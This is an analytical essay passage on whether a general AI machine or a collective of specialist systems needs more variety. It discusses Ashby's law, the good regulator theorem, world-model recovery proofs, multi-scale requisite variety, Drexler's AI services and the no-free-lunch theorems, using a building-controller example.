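In *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries*, Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026) explain much of the disagreement by looking at the neurons inside the experts. For each of several kinds of text, including mathematics, medicine and code, they selected the 6.25% of neurons that contributed most. Across six models, two samples of the same kind of text shared 58–74% of these neurons, while samples of different kinds shared only 15–24%. Random selection would give about 6%. The specialised neurons were spread unevenly over experts that also served other subjects. For any one subject, 13–23% of the experts held 66–83% of the neurons selected for that subject alone.

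Specialisation is therefore real, but it doesn't follow the boundaries between experts. The neurons for medicine sit among those for mathematics and code, so nobody could simply extract a medical specialist from such a model. Each response also doesn't seem to depend on a separate stored part. When Zhou and colleagues removed a quarter of the neurons, chosen for low importance, the models kept 91–98% of their performance on average.

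### The good regulator theorem

Even if a general machine doesn't have to store every response, a well-known claim holds that it must contain a model of whatever it regulates. The claim comes from *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System* (Conant and Ashby, 1970), but the paper's theorem is narrower than its title.

The theorem concerns a regulator's actions R, the states S of the rest of the system, and the outcomes Z. Each pair of action and state has a fixed outcome, and each state has a fixed probability. The regulator is a rule that assigns probabilities to the actions in each state. It is optimal if the entropy of the outcomes, H(Z), is as low as possible. According to the theorem, the simplest optimal regulator follows a mapping h from S to R, so it always takes the same action in the same state.

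To prove this, suppose an optimal regulator sometimes takes one action and sometimes another in the same state, and the two actions lead to different outcomes. Shifting a little probability from one action to the other, in the right direction, would make the outcome probabilities more unequal and so lower the entropy. But the entropy was already as low as possible, so the two actions must lead to the same outcome. The regulator can then drop one of them without loss. Doing this in every state leaves one action per state, which is the mapping h.

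Conant and Ashby acknowledged that some optimal regulators are not models, though they considered those unnecessarily complex. A more serious problem is that the theorem requires very little of a "model". Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) object in *General agents contain world models* that the mapping may assign the same action to every state. For example, the controller that always floods the basement keeps the entropy at zero and no regulator could be simpler, so under the theorem it is a model of the building. So is a list of twelve faults and their repairs, although nobody could use the list to predict what happens when two faults coincide.

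Later results define "model" in other ways. *The Algorithmic Regulator* (Ruffini, 2025) points to the internal model principle, which engineers had developed by 1976. For linear systems, a controller that completely cancels a class of disturbances must contain a copy of the process that generates them. For example, a controller that cancels a steady hum must contain something that oscillates at the same frequency. This is a much stronger claim about the controller's contents, but it assumes perfect regulation, and no equally general version exists for nonlinear systems.

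Ruffini replaces these conditions with program length. Let Δ be the number of bits by which the regulator shortens the shortest description of the world's output, compared with leaving the world alone. Let M be the number of bits that one saves in describing the world if one already knows the regulator. Given the regulated output x, the probability of any particular pair of world W and regulator R satisfies

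P(W, R | x) ≤ C · 2^M · 2^(−Δ),

where C is a constant. If regulation makes the output much simpler, the regulator therefore probably carries a lot of information about its world. The word "probably" depends on an assumption that shorter programs are more likely. The shortest description is also uncomputable, so in practice one has to estimate Δ with a compression program.

*A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents* (Virgo, Biehl and colleagues, 2025) instead defines a regulator as good if there is some set of starting conditions from which the regulator and its environment stay within acceptable limits for ever. The paper proves that an observer can always interpret such a regulator as having beliefs about its environment and updating them as signals arrive. Because these beliefs may be trivial, the theorem also covers simple robots that appear to manage without any model, but it can't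 establish that a general machine needs more knowledge than a specialist.

### What can be recovered from a general agent

Richens and colleagues obtain a stronger result by considering an agent that can pursue many goals. "World model" has no settled meaning, and *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) mentions meanings ranging from video generators to learned simulators. Here it means an estimate of the probability P that action *a* in state *s* leads to next state *s′*, for every combination of *s*, *a* and *s′*.

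Their assumptions are strict. The environment has finitely many states and at least two actions, its probabilities never change, every state is reachable from every other, and the agent can see the current state. The agent always makes the same choice in the same circumstances. It accepts goals with up to n steps in order, as well as either-or combinations of such goals. For each goal, its chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. Anyone who can question such an agent can then work out an estimate P̂ with

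|P̂ − P| ≤ √(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

The method amounts to offering the agent bets. Suppose we want to know how often resetting a breaker in the building works. We give the controller a goal that it can meet in either of two ways: reset the breaker fifty times with at most thirty successes, or fifty times with more than thirty. Its first action commits it to one of these and so shows which it treats as more likely. We repeat this with other thresholds, and the threshold at which its choice switches gives an estimate of how often a reset works.

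For P = 0.5 and an agent that always does as well as possible (δ = 0), the bound on the error is 0.1 at n = 51 and 0.01 at n = 5,001. Even an agent that often fails must contain an accurate model if it keeps up the same relative performance on long enough goals. The model may still be poor for rare events, because the error can be large compared with a small P.

The result does not extend to agents that pursue only immediate outcomes. Richens and colleagues prove that even if such an agent chooses perfectly, its choices put no useful limits on the probabilities of what its actions will lead to. For example, the simple building controller's list gives flushing as the best response to a blocked drain, but not whether flushing works 60% or 99% of the time. Long, varied goals make the world model necessary, and a specialist with long goals in its own domain may need one too.

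They also tested the method on agents in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. All the agents failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumption. The method still recovered the probabilities with a small average error because the agents performed well enough on average. As the agents mastered longer goals, the error fell at about the rate the theorem predicts. These results are encouraging, though the environment was tiny.

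*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes two of the assumptions. The agent may choose at random, provided δ is below one half, and it does not need to see the whole state. The paper also proves a version for less general agents, which need to handle only goals with two alternatives.

These theorems establish that the information is present in the agent's choices, but not where the agent stores it or whether the agent uses it to plan. An enormous table with the right choice for every goal would also satisfy them. The method does not depend on what is inside the agent, so the result should hold equally for several machines that together made the same choices. A general machine must therefore contain information about how its world works, which is not the same as a copy of every specialist it replaces.

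### Does human-level variety need another level?

Nikolić (2015), in *Only T3-AI can reach human-level intelligence*, uses requisite variety to argue that deep learning is not enough. He distinguishes systems by how many levels of adaptation they have. Conventional AI has two levels, a network that acts on the world and slow learning that changes the network. He believes people have a third, which reorganises the network within about a second in response to what they perceive.

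His argument has four steps:

1. A brain has about 10¹⁴ synapses (connections between neurons), each of which can store 4.6 bits. This gives 4.6 × 10¹⁴ bits, which Nikolić equates with about 10¹⁵ states.
2. A vocabulary of 15,000 words allows about 2 × 10¹⁸ five-word sentences of the form adjective, noun, verb, adjective, noun.
3. A brain with only two levels and no time to learn therefore could not tell most of these sentences apart, but people easily can.
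4. A fast third level multiplies the possibilities. If that level has 10¹² states and the part of the network it controls has 10¹⁰, together they have 10²², which is enough.

The first step makes a serious error by treating the number of bits as the number of states. Twenty bits of memory have 2²⁰ states, which is more than a million, and 4.6 × 10¹⁴ bits have 2 raised to that power. About 61 bits are enough to give each of the five-word sentences its own state, so the third level isn't needed to make up a shortage of states. Doubling the number of synapses squares the number of states, but Nikolić assumes that variety grows in proportion to size, and so he says that a two-level brain would need ten million times its mass to reach 10²² states.

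A brain could recognise words and combine them by rule, and it would then need no stored template for a sentence it had never met. One could defend the figure of 10¹⁵ as a count of such templates, one for each sentence the brain recognises, and Nikolić does describe memory in this way. A brain that worked like this would resemble the adding machine with the table of 810,000 sums.

Deep networks have come much further than his argument allows. Qwen3-30B-A3B has about 30 billion parameters, which at 16 bits each take up about a thousandth of the storage he gives the brain. That is far too little to hold a template of every five-word sentence, but the model can process any of them because it takes in each word separately. Wang and colleagues list software engineering, mathematical proof and scientific discovery among the fields where agents built on language models have made progress.

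A defender might reply that these models do have a third level. Nikolić suggests that switching individual neurons on or off in response to the input would be enough, and the router in a mixture-of-experts model does something close to this for every token. That reply would support the claim that a third level is needed, but not the conclusion about deep learning, because the router is an ordinary part of a deep network.

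### Does learning escape the law?

Nikolić is right that learning lets a machine reuse limited storage. His example is a memory with room for a million characters. It holds only a few books at once, but over the years it can hold any number if someone keeps replacing the contents. A building controller might have room for only eight repairs and learn the others as the faults occur, replacing some it hasn't used recently. Over a year it could handle all twelve faults.

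This doesn't break Ashby's law, because only responses that come in time count. If a drain blocks and the controller takes an hour to learn to flush it, that response counts only if the building can stand an hour with a blocked drain. A learning machine's range of responses therefore includes new ones only if it can learn them in time.

A controller can learn the right action only if that action is among those it can try. It learns from its sensors or from a teacher, so the rate at which they supply information limits how fast it can acquire new responses. Learning changes when a machine acquires its variety and where that variety comes from, but the minimum variety it needs when it acts is the same as for a machine that had every response from the start.

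## How the responses of a collective add up

None of the three specialists in the building can deal with all twelve faults, and none of them needs to. A collective can handle a task if at least one member can, so its coverage is the union of what its members cover:

coverage = |A₁ ∪ A₂ ∪ … ∪ Aₖ| / N.

Here Aᵢ is the set of tasks that member i can handle, k is the number of members and N is the number of tasks in the task set. Each specialist covers a different four of the twelve faults, so the union is all twelve. If the water controller could also start the standby circulation pump, the three specialists would have thirteen repairs in total but would still cover twelve faults.

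A member has to cover the whole task set alone only if the other members can't help. For example, if twenty copies of a controller each run a different building, no copy can flush a drain in another's building, so every copy needs all twelve repairs. But in this case there are twenty task sets, and each copy is the entire regulator for one of them.

### What overlap adds

Suppose the owner installs a second heating controller with the same four repairs as the first. The coverage stays the same, but the heating becomes more reliable. If each controller is out of order 10% of the time and they break down independently, both are out of order only 1% of the time. If they usually fail together, for instance because they share a power supply, the second adds much less reliability.

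In their work on Agent Cybernetics, Wang and colleagues recommend teams of agents because a single agent with limited variety can't handle every way a job may go wrong, while a team can have more variety than any of its members. They call this redundancy through variety, and their examples include majority votes, debates between agents, and models that judge other models' output. But variety and redundancy compete for places in a team, since a new member adds variety if it can do something the others can't and redundancy if it can do what they already do. Wang and colleagues leave open how to assign roles to maximise a team's variety without redundant overlap.

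Majority voting mostly adds reliability. If three controllers each pick the right repair 80% of the time, and their mistakes are independent, at least two of them are right 89.6% of the time. But voting can't unblock a drain if none of the three can flush it.

Repeated attempts by one model are a less clear case. If a language model solves a certain problem in one attempt out of ten, ten independent attempts have a 65% chance of including a correct solution. The extra attempts make a correct solution more likely to appear, but it was already among the model's possible responses. They help only if a person or program can recognise the correct solution, and they don't help with a problem the model never solves.

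### Choosing the right specialist

The union gives the coverage a collective would have if every fault reached a member that could repair it. Getting each fault to the right member also takes variety. With one fault at a time and all twelve equally likely, choosing among three specialists takes log₂ 3 = 1.58 bits, and choosing among that specialist's four repairs takes log₂ 4 = 2 bits. The total is 3.58 bits, the same as the minimum for a single controller. If a dispatcher chooses the specialist, it makes 44% of the selection, which an analysis of the specialists alone would miss.

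The dispatcher's share depends on how narrow the specialists are.

| Controllers | Repairs in each | Dispatcher's choice (bits) | Controller's choice (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 0 | 3.58 |
| 2 | 6 | 1 | 2.58 |
| 3 | 4 | 1.58 | 2 |
| 6 | 2 | 2.58 | 1 |
| 12 | 1 | 3.58 | 0 |

If twelve controllers have one repair each, the dispatcher makes the whole choice. Under the working rule, a system is one machine if a single chooser can draw on all its responses, so this arrangement is a general machine with twelve tools. Making the specialists narrower therefore moves selection to the dispatcher without reducing the amount of it.

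If the dispatcher sends one fault in ten to the wrong controller, the building gets the right repair at most 90% of the time, even though the three specialists together have all twelve repairs. The dispatcher needs less detail than a specialist because it only has to identify the domain, but that may still be difficult. A cold radiator could mean a stuck valve, which is a heating fault, or a tripped breaker that has stopped the pump, which is a power fault. To tell them apart, the dispatcher needs some information about both domains.

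The building doesn't need a dispatcher if each specialist detects the faults in its own domain. Each specialist then needs a fifth response, to do nothing, because the water controller mustn't close the main valve when a breaker trips. The 1.58 bits of selection are still needed, but the specialists now supply them by each deciding whether a fault is theirs. This arrangement fails if two specialists act on the same fault, or if none does. A specialist trained only on its own domain may be poor at recognising faults outside it, just as an image classifier trained only on dog breeds will label a cat as one of those breeds.

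In a collective with thousands of members, finding the right one for a task becomes a search problem. *Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) suggests using embeddings, lists of numbers that place similar items close together. If tasks and AI services have embeddings in the same space, the system can send each task to a service near it. Drexler cites an algorithm that finds a hundred near neighbours among more than ten million items in milliseconds on a single processor. The online retailer Alibaba used it to recommend products.

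Search speed is therefore unlikely to be the main obstacle. Choosing one of ten million services takes about 23 bits, and the embeddings have to capture every distinction the choice depends on. "Drain the tank" and "drain the battery" are similar phrases but call for different controllers. Drexler allows for further selection criteria that distance doesn't capture well, and cases like this would need them.

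### When every domain needs attention at once

When faults arrive one at a time, the specialists' responses are alternatives, so their numbers add to give 4 + 4 + 4 = 12. If the specialists all act at once, the numbers multiply. Suppose each domain is always in one of four conditions, each condition needs its own setting, and the domains' conditions are independent. The building then has 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 joint conditions, or 6 bits. Three specialists with 2 bits each can produce all 64 combinations of settings without a dispatcher or any messages between them.

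A single controller also needs 64 joint responses, which it can produce by choosing one of four settings for each of the three domains. Both arrangements use the same twelve settings.

This result depends on the domains not affecting each other. Suppose one of the four heating conditions is a hard frost and one of the four power conditions is a mains failure. The water controller can ignore either one alone. If they occur together, the generator can't run the heating, and the pipes will freeze unless the water controller drains them.

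The frost and the mains failure coincide in four of the 64 joint conditions, one for each condition of the water domain. The right water response is the same in all four, so the building now needs only 61 different joint responses, or 5.93 bits. That is slightly less variety than before, but the three specialists can no longer manage it.

The water controller needs a fifth response, draining the pipes, which raises its variety from 2 bits to 2.32. It also needs information about both the frost and the mains failure, or a signal from something that has that information. Information about the mains failure alone isn't enough, because 12 of the 16 joint conditions with a mains failure have no frost, and draining the pipes would be a mistake in those.

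A single controller also needs the extra response, but it already receives readings from all three domains, so it doesn't need messages from other controllers. The owner could also avoid the messages by giving the water controller a thermometer on the pipes, so that it detects for itself when they are close to freezing. How much specialists have to communicate therefore depends on how the designer divides the domains and the sensors. Experiments with teams of AI agents have measured the overhead of this communication.

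There can be many combinations like this. The twelve original faults form 66 pairs, of which 18 fall within one domain and 48 across two. If a pair across two domains needs only the two ordinary repairs, the specialists can deal with it independently. If it needs a special response, they have the same difficulty as with the frost. With a hundred specialists and four faults for each, there are 79,200 pairs across domains. Engineers could test every specialist thoroughly on its own faults and still overestimate what the collective can do. A single controller wouldn't automatically handle these pairs either, because it would also need the right response for each special case.

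### Variety at every scale

The building with the frost has enough variety in total but not in the right place. Siegenfeld and Bar-Yam (2022), in *A Formal Definition of Scale-dependent Complexity*, extend Ashby's law to cover such cases. For each part xᵢ of a system, they define yᵢ as the conditions that require different responses from that part. The system matches its environment if, for every part,

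H(yᵢ | xᵢ) = 0.

Someone who could see only the part's response could therefore work out which of those conditions it faced, so the part never gives the same response to two conditions that need different ones.

The simplest example has two thermostats in separate rooms, each of which can be on or off. The thermostats must be able to switch independently if the rooms need heat independently, and their states must be correlated if the rooms' needs are correlated.

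Requiring a match for every part is stricter than requiring one for the whole system. Suppose an electrician crosses the wires, so that each thermostat responds to the temperature in the other room. The pair still has a different state for each of the four combinations of needs, so it has enough variety as a whole. But each room now gets the heat that the other one needs. If the rooms' needs are independent, the pair fails the stricter requirement, because each thermostat's state gives no information about its own room.

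The matching condition implies H(xᵢ) ≥ H(yᵢ), so every member of a collective must have enough variety for its own share of the work, but none needs enough for the whole. The water controller's share has five conditions once the frost is included, and a controller with four responses can't match them. Siegenfeld and Bar-Yam also show that the requirement applies to any group of members and the corresponding part of the environment.

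*An Information-Theoretic Formalism for Multiscale Structure in Complex Systems* (Allen, Stacey and Bar-Yam, 2014) defines the scale of a behaviour as the number of parts engaged in it. Large-scale behaviour requires redundancy, because if many parts act together, observing one of them gives information about the others.

To measure a system's complexity C(n) at each scale n, Siegenfeld and Bar-Yam split its parts into two groups, then split one of those groups, and continue until every part is separate. C(1) is the entropy of the whole system. For larger n, C(n) is the mutual information between the two groups created by the split that raises the number of groups from n − 1 to n.

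If a system X matches its environment Y, then

C_X(n) ≥ C_Y(n) at every scale n.

This is the multi-scale law of requisite variety. It holds for every way of splitting the system, provided the environment is split in the same way. The complexities also obey a sum rule:

Σ C(n) = Σ H(xᵢ).

A system's complexity, summed over all scales, equals the sum of its parts' separate entropies. So if what each part does individually stays the same, the system can gain complexity at large scales only by losing it at small ones.

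For three controllers with 2 bits each, the total is always 6 bits, but its distribution depends on how the controllers behave together.

| Behaviour of the three controllers | C(1) | C(2) | C(3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully independent | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| One bit in common, one bit each of their own | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| In lockstep | 2 | 2 | 2 |

Independent controllers share no information, so separating them adds nothing after the first scale. Controllers in lockstep have only four joint states, or 2 bits, and each of the two separations reveals 2 bits of shared information. They can do far fewer things than independent controllers, but they act together in each. Siegenfeld and Bar-Yam mention an army of ants, which may have much small-scale complexity but can move a large object only by coordinating.

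They find the same trade-off in a hierarchy of seven people. If everyone follows the leader, the group has the same complexity at every scale from one to seven. If the lower ranks have some freedom, complexity increases at small scales and decreases at large ones. Government policy can be too uniform or too local. A uniform national education policy can't meet needs that differ from town to town, and towns that each set their own rules can't effectively regulate a company that operates in all of them.

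In the frost example, if the 64 joint conditions are equally likely and we separate the water domain first, the environment has complexities of 5.88, 0.34 and 0 bits at scales 1, 2 and 3. The 0.34 bits at scale 2 come from the link between the water response and the other two domains. Three independent controllers have zero complexity at that scale, however many responses each has. The law therefore rules them out, although Ashby's original version, applied to the building as a whole, would not.

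The law doesn't specify how the parts become coordinated. Two unconnected thermostats will switch together if their rooms happen to get cold at the same time. If the aim is to heat both rooms or neither, the thermostats have to be connected. The missing 0.34 bits in the building could likewise come from messages or from the thermometer on the pipes.

Like Ashby's law, the multi-scale law can show that a system is bound to fail but can't show that it will succeed. The choice of splits is also somewhat arbitrary. An earlier definition of the complexity profile avoided this, but it meant that adding a part could reduce a system's complexity at large scales. A system that coped well with its environment could then be counted as having too little complexity. Siegenfeld and Bar-Yam accept many possible profiles to get a law that holds for all of them.

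The law also applies to a single controller. If it operates the heating, water and power equipment, each of those three parts still has to match its conditions. The controller's advantage is that it can coordinate them directly.

### How much a team can handle

In *Requisite Variety and Its Implications for the Control of Complex Systems* (1958), Ashby considered the same problem for people, starting from the limit on how much information one person can process. A team of n people may have a much higher limit, perhaps n times as high, but only if it is efficiently organised. Ashby added that until recently "our understanding of organization has been pitifully small".

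The variety of the building's three controllers as a team depends on how they are organised. Each has 2 bits. If they act independently and all at once, the team has 6 bits, three times as much as one controller, which matches Ashby's factor of n. If one acts at a time and a dispatcher chooses which, the dispatcher and the team together have 3.58 bits, or 1.8 times as much as one controller. If all three act in lockstep, the team still has only 2 bits. Ashby was right to qualify the factor of n with "perhaps", because it is a best case for work that divides into independent parts.

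Communication can lower the figure further. Suppose each person can handle ten messages an hour and must spend one on each colleague. A team of n people then has n(11 − n) messages an hour left for the job. That is 10 for one person, 30 for a team of five or six, and none for a team of eleven. Real teams avoid this by limiting who talks to whom, which is one reason to divide work where the connections are weakest.

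### Can narrow services cover everything?

A union of specialists leaves gaps wherever nobody foresaw a task. Drexler argues that a collection of AI services can nevertheless become comprehensive. Rohin Shah's 2019 summary of *Reframing Superintelligence* defines a service as an AI system that does a limited job within fixed limits on time and resources. The argument has four steps:

1. Existing services cover some tasks and leave others uncovered.
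2. Developing a new service is itself a task.
3. A service that performs this task can create whatever service is missing, either by training a new system or by combining old ones.
4. The collection as a whole can therefore perform any task, which makes it generally intelligent.

Drexler pictures the services as tiles on a space of possible tasks. Broad services are large tiles, narrow ones are small, and the size of each tile doesn't determine how much they cover together. A service that develops others is a "broad but high-latency" tile, because the first use of each new service takes time, data and computation. Drexler also imagines AI research systems that look for new designs and training methods when the ordinary development service fails. Their tiles are broader still and require more resources.

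The claim about tile size is correct, since it is the union rule. The claim that the collection can perform any task is more doubtful, because a new service, like any learned response, counts only if it is ready in time, and software cannot operate a valve that has no motor.

A bigger question is whether the service that develops services is itself a general machine. Suppose the building could have a thousand rare faults besides the usual twelve, each needing its own response. The three specialists cover 12 of the 1,012 faults, or 1.2%. The owner then adds a developer that can produce a suitable controller for 900 of the rare faults, but only 300 of those can wait until the new controller is ready. Coverage rises to 312 faults, or 31%.

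If each new controller handles one fault, the developer must be able to produce at least 300 different controllers. That is 8.2 bits of variety, more than twice what the twelve repairs require. If it produces fewer controllers that each handle many faults, those controllers are broad themselves. Either way, some member of the collection has a wide range of responses. The developer can be general in its responses without storing much, since it may be a short program that gets most of its information from training data.

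Drexler answers that development also breaks down into narrower tasks. Interpreting a request, choosing a design, testing the result and monitoring it in use can each be a separate service, so the developer would delegate and coordinate. This could keep each component fairly narrow. But for tasks of every kind, something still has to recognise when a task is new, divide it up and put the results together. Such a coordinator resembles the dispatcher that had twelve single-repair controllers but made the whole choice itself.

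In the comments on Shah's summary, Wei Dai asked how anyone could build a service that predicts how disruptive a new technology will be, when there is so little past data to train it on. A general-purpose reasoner might manage, but it could also replace many of the narrow services. Shah replied that he had no detailed picture of how such services would work, but he compared the idea to methods that break a hard question into smaller ones until a simple system can answer each. Drexler's third step therefore assumes that every missing service can either be trained on available data or be divided into services that can. This is plausible for many tasks, but neither Drexler nor Shah shows that it holds for all.

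Shah also doubted that a collection of services would remain the better option, because in computer vision and language processing, single systems trained on the whole task had overtaken systems assembled from hand-designed components. Shah expected services to come first, since they need less computing power, but expected a single general agent to outperform them at most tasks once someone could build one. This argument is about performance and doesn't affect the claim that a collection can have the same coverage.

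In 2019 Drexler found it difficult even to imagine what it would mean for one system to generalise across the whole range of human knowledge. After OpenAI released the language model GPT-4, he acknowledged that he had expected specialised systems to provide specialised services, whereas language models were a single general technology that could translate, summarise, answer medical questions and write code. He thought this significantly, though not decisively, weakened his argument that a general agent would have to be more complex than a set of services. He still thought the services model described practice well, because developers adapt general models to particular jobs through further training and instructions.

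A language model can write a small program for a job nobody anticipated, which is what Drexler's development service was supposed to do. The model is itself a general machine that can do a wide range of tasks. So Drexler was right that a collection of mostly narrow services can have very wide coverage, but the most practical way to fill its gaps now is to include a general machine.

The specialists may also be copies of one general model with different instructions. Each copy could then cover much of the task set alone, though its role uses only a small part of what it can do. Narrower members could together cover the full set, but giving an existing model a new role is often easier than building a specialist from scratch.

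## What breadth costs a single machine

A general machine and a collective of specialists can cover the same tasks, but coverage measures only whether each response is good enough. One controller might handle all twelve faults in the building and still be slower or less accurate at each than a controller for one domain. If it were much worse, some of its responses would no longer be good enough, and it would cover fewer faults.

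Whether breadth has to cause such a loss depends on what counts as equal resources. Suppose a general controller takes 300 units of training. A water specialist that also gets 300 units never has to be worse at water faults, because its builders could train it the same way as the general controller and then use it only for water. But three such specialists would take 900 units in total.

If the three specialists have to share 300 units, the general controller has the advantage instead. Its builders could put three 100-unit specialists in one machine and add a dispatcher, which the collective may need anyway, so the general controller never has to perform worse than the collective. Both arguments concern what ideal builders could do, and ordinary training may not find the best arrangement, so how much a machine actually loses by being general is mostly an empirical question.

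### The case for specialists

Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026), in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, argue that AI developers should stop aiming for generality. They want different AI systems for tasks such as protein folding and doing laundry. Yann LeCun, a co-author, has long criticised the idea of general intelligence.

The argument against a general machine starts from finite resources. If a machine spreads a fixed amount of energy over infinitely many tasks, the share for each approaches zero, so a machine that concentrates on a finite set will do better. But no finite machine could do everything, and the argument is much weaker against a machine with a stated task set. If that set is twelve faults, an equal share is a twelfth of the energy, and even that assumes that nothing the machine learns about one fault helps with another.

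Goldfeder and colleagues argue from ecology that organisms face trade-offs. A generalist species has traits suited to several environments but never the ideal combination for any one of them, and natural selection tends to favour a close fit to local conditions. They expect a similar pressure on AI, since users will abandon models that are too expensive or too inaccurate in the domains they care about. The analogy is weaker for software than for bodies. A bird has only one beak, and a beak that cracks seeds is poor at reaching nectar, but a computer can load a different program for each job. Nature also has successful generalists, such as rats.

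A closer parallel in machine learning is negative transfer, where training on one task makes a model worse at another. The tasks may need more capacity than the network has, or they may require different values for the same parameters. Suppose a controller should wait two minutes before acting on a water alarm and six minutes before acting on a heating alarm. If it has only one delay setting, training might settle on four minutes, which is wrong for both. A controller with two settings could use the right delay for each alarm, provided it can tell them apart. This interference comes from too little capacity or information, and a larger machine may have enough of both.

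Goldfeder and colleagues acknowledge that training on several tasks can also help when the tasks share structure. They add that a machine that folds both proteins and laundry might match a protein specialist if it developed specialised parts inside. They regard mixture-of-experts models as an example of such internal specialisation. But under the working rule, a machine with specialised parts is still one machine if a single chooser can draw on all of them. Their argument therefore supports specialisation more than separate machines.

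They also point out that many planning problems are intractable in the worst case, so an agent that faces only certain environments and goals can take shortcuts that an agent built to handle any of them cannot. A general machine can use the same shortcuts once it recognises which kind of problem it has, but it has to do the work of recognising it, which a specialist's users have already done by choosing the specialist.

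### The no-free-lunch theorem

Goldfeder and colleagues rely most on the no-free-lunch theorem, which they summarise as the claim that no single algorithm works best for every problem. The theorem is more specific than that, and it also applies to specialised machines.

Wolpert and Macready (1997), in *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, considered algorithms that search for the best item in a finite set X, such as the hottest of twelve points along a pipe. A problem is a function f that gives each item a value from a finite set Y, so there are |Y|^|X| possible problems. At each step, the algorithm looks at the values it has found so far and picks an item it hasn't tried. After m steps it has seen a sequence of m values, d. For any two algorithms a₁ and a₂,

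Σ P(d | f, m, a₁) = Σ P(d | f, m, a₂),

where both sums run over every possible f and give each the same weight. Every sequence of values therefore turns up equally often with either algorithm, and any score based only on those values has the same average. If the aim is to find the highest value, an algorithm that heads uphill does no better on average than one that heads downhill. The theorem counts distinct tries and ignores running time.

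A version for learning concerns problems with two possible labels. Averaged over all such problems, every learner labels exactly 50% of unseen examples correctly. For example, if a controller must decide whether each of three new alarms is real or false, there are 2³ = 8 possible combinations. Whatever the controller predicts, it gets three right in one case, two right in three cases, one right in three cases and none right in the last, which makes 12 correct labels out of 24. *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning* (2022) uses a similar example with eight equally likely situations, in which every learning algorithm has an expected error of one half. Past alarms don't help when all the combinations are equally likely, because any pattern in them is as likely to break as to continue.

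The theorem gives no advantage to a collective. Three specialists and a dispatcher together form an algorithm, so their average over all problems is the same 50%. *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (Wolpert, 2020) makes a similar point about a scientist who has several favourite learning algorithms and uses whichever does best on held-out data. That procedure is itself a learning algorithm, and over all possible problems it does no better than choosing whichever does worst on the held-out data.

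Specialists avoid the theorem only because they face a limited range of problems. A general machine with a stated task set does too.

### Why real problems are different

Igel and Toussaint (2004) give a more precise version in *A No-Free-Lunch Theorem for Non-Uniform Distributions of Target Functions*. All search algorithms have the same average performance over a set of functions if and only if the set is closed under permutation, meaning that if a function is in the set, so is every function that assigns the same values to the items in a different order.

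Most sets of practical problems are not closed under permutation. Suppose an engineer knows that the temperature along the pipe rises steadily to one peak and then falls. Five well-chosen readings are always enough to find the hottest of the twelve points, because each comparison rules out everything on one side. If the same temperatures could occur in any order, the engineer would need all twelve readings to be sure. Shuffling the temperatures usually destroys the single peak, so the set of single-peaked pipes isn't closed under permutation, and one method can therefore be better than another on every pipe in the set.

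*The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues, 2023) argues that real problems in very different fields all tend to be simple. Simplicity here means low Kolmogorov complexity, which is the length of the shortest program that produces the data. Random data, like the table of random sums, almost never have a short program, but real datasets are highly compressible. In one experiment, the researchers rearranged tables of advertisement clicks and airline delays into pictures and gave them to networks designed for image recognition. The networks fitted the correct labels better than random labels, although the tables looked nothing like photographs.

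Wolpert warns against concluding that an algorithm is good just because real problems are not uniformly distributed. An algorithm does well only if it suits the problems that actually occur, and preferring simple explanations means assuming something about what those problems are like. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) makes that assumption openly, arguing that the world is obviously full of structure. Goldblum and colleagues are more persuasive because they support the assumption with data.

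Their result, however, concerns learning methods, and one method can still produce a separate trained network for each field. It also doesn't imply that a broad method is the best in every field. A specialist that already knows the pipe has a single peak will beat a learner that has to discover this first. The theorem allows for a general machine that is good at many real tasks, but how well it compares with specialists remains open.

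### Capable of learning anything, or of doing it?

In late 2025 Yann LeCun said on a podcast that general intelligence doesn't exist, and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, disagreed publicly. The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"* quotes the exchange. Hassabis accused LeCun of confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. He accepted that any finite system must specialise to some extent in the problems it learns from, but argued that a general system's architecture could learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data. In his view, human brains and today's large AI models come close to this.

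Goldfeder and colleagues attribute the reply to both Hassabis and Elon Musk, though Musk's part was small. Musk wrote "Demis is right," according to Benzinga's *Elon Musk Backs Demis Hassabis In Dispute With Meta's Yann LeCun*.

They answer that people have neither kind of intelligence. Even if a brain could in principle compute anything, its memory, time and attention are limited, so it can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems. People think their intelligence is general because they don't notice what they can't do. A count of possible rules supports their claim that the fraction is tiny. Ten on-off sensors have 1,024 possible combinations of readings, so there are 2^1024 different rules for which combinations should trigger an alarm. That number has 309 digits, and no physical memory could hold more than a tiny part of a list of those rules.

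The two sides disagree less than their tone suggests. Hassabis describes what a system could learn without limits, while Goldfeder and colleagues describe what it can do within them. The limits matter when comparing one machine with several, because a machine can't use a response that would take it a thousand years to learn. But the fraction of all possible problems a machine can solve doesn't matter much, since almost none of those 2^1024 alarm rules would be useful to anyone.

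Chess shows how the two views can both be right. LeCun says that people are bad at it because they don't have enough memory to explore the tree of possible moves, and that machines are far better. Hassabis replies that it is remarkable people invented chess at all. People also invented chess programs, and a person allowed to consult one can produce its moves, just as a chatbot with a chess program among its tools can.

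### A learner that specialises on demand

Goldfeder and colleagues propose that the field aim for "superhuman adaptable intelligence" instead of artificial general intelligence. Such a system could learn to outperform people at any task people can do, and learn useful tasks that people can't. They would measure it by how quickly it learns new skills, since nobody could test every skill separately.

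This ideal can be one machine. If its owner needs protein structures predicted on Monday and laundry folded on Tuesday, the same system could learn each job in turn. It becomes a general machine in the ordinary sense if it keeps its old skills, but if it has to overwrite them, it is general only for an owner who can wait while it relearns.

They doubt that a single system could adapt as people do, because the brain is a system of systems, and they expect adaptation to require a variety of models. But by the working rule, a brain is one machine with varied parts. They propose that designers avoid a uniform architecture and judge a system by how quickly it learns, and one machine could satisfy both.

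### The economic case for generality

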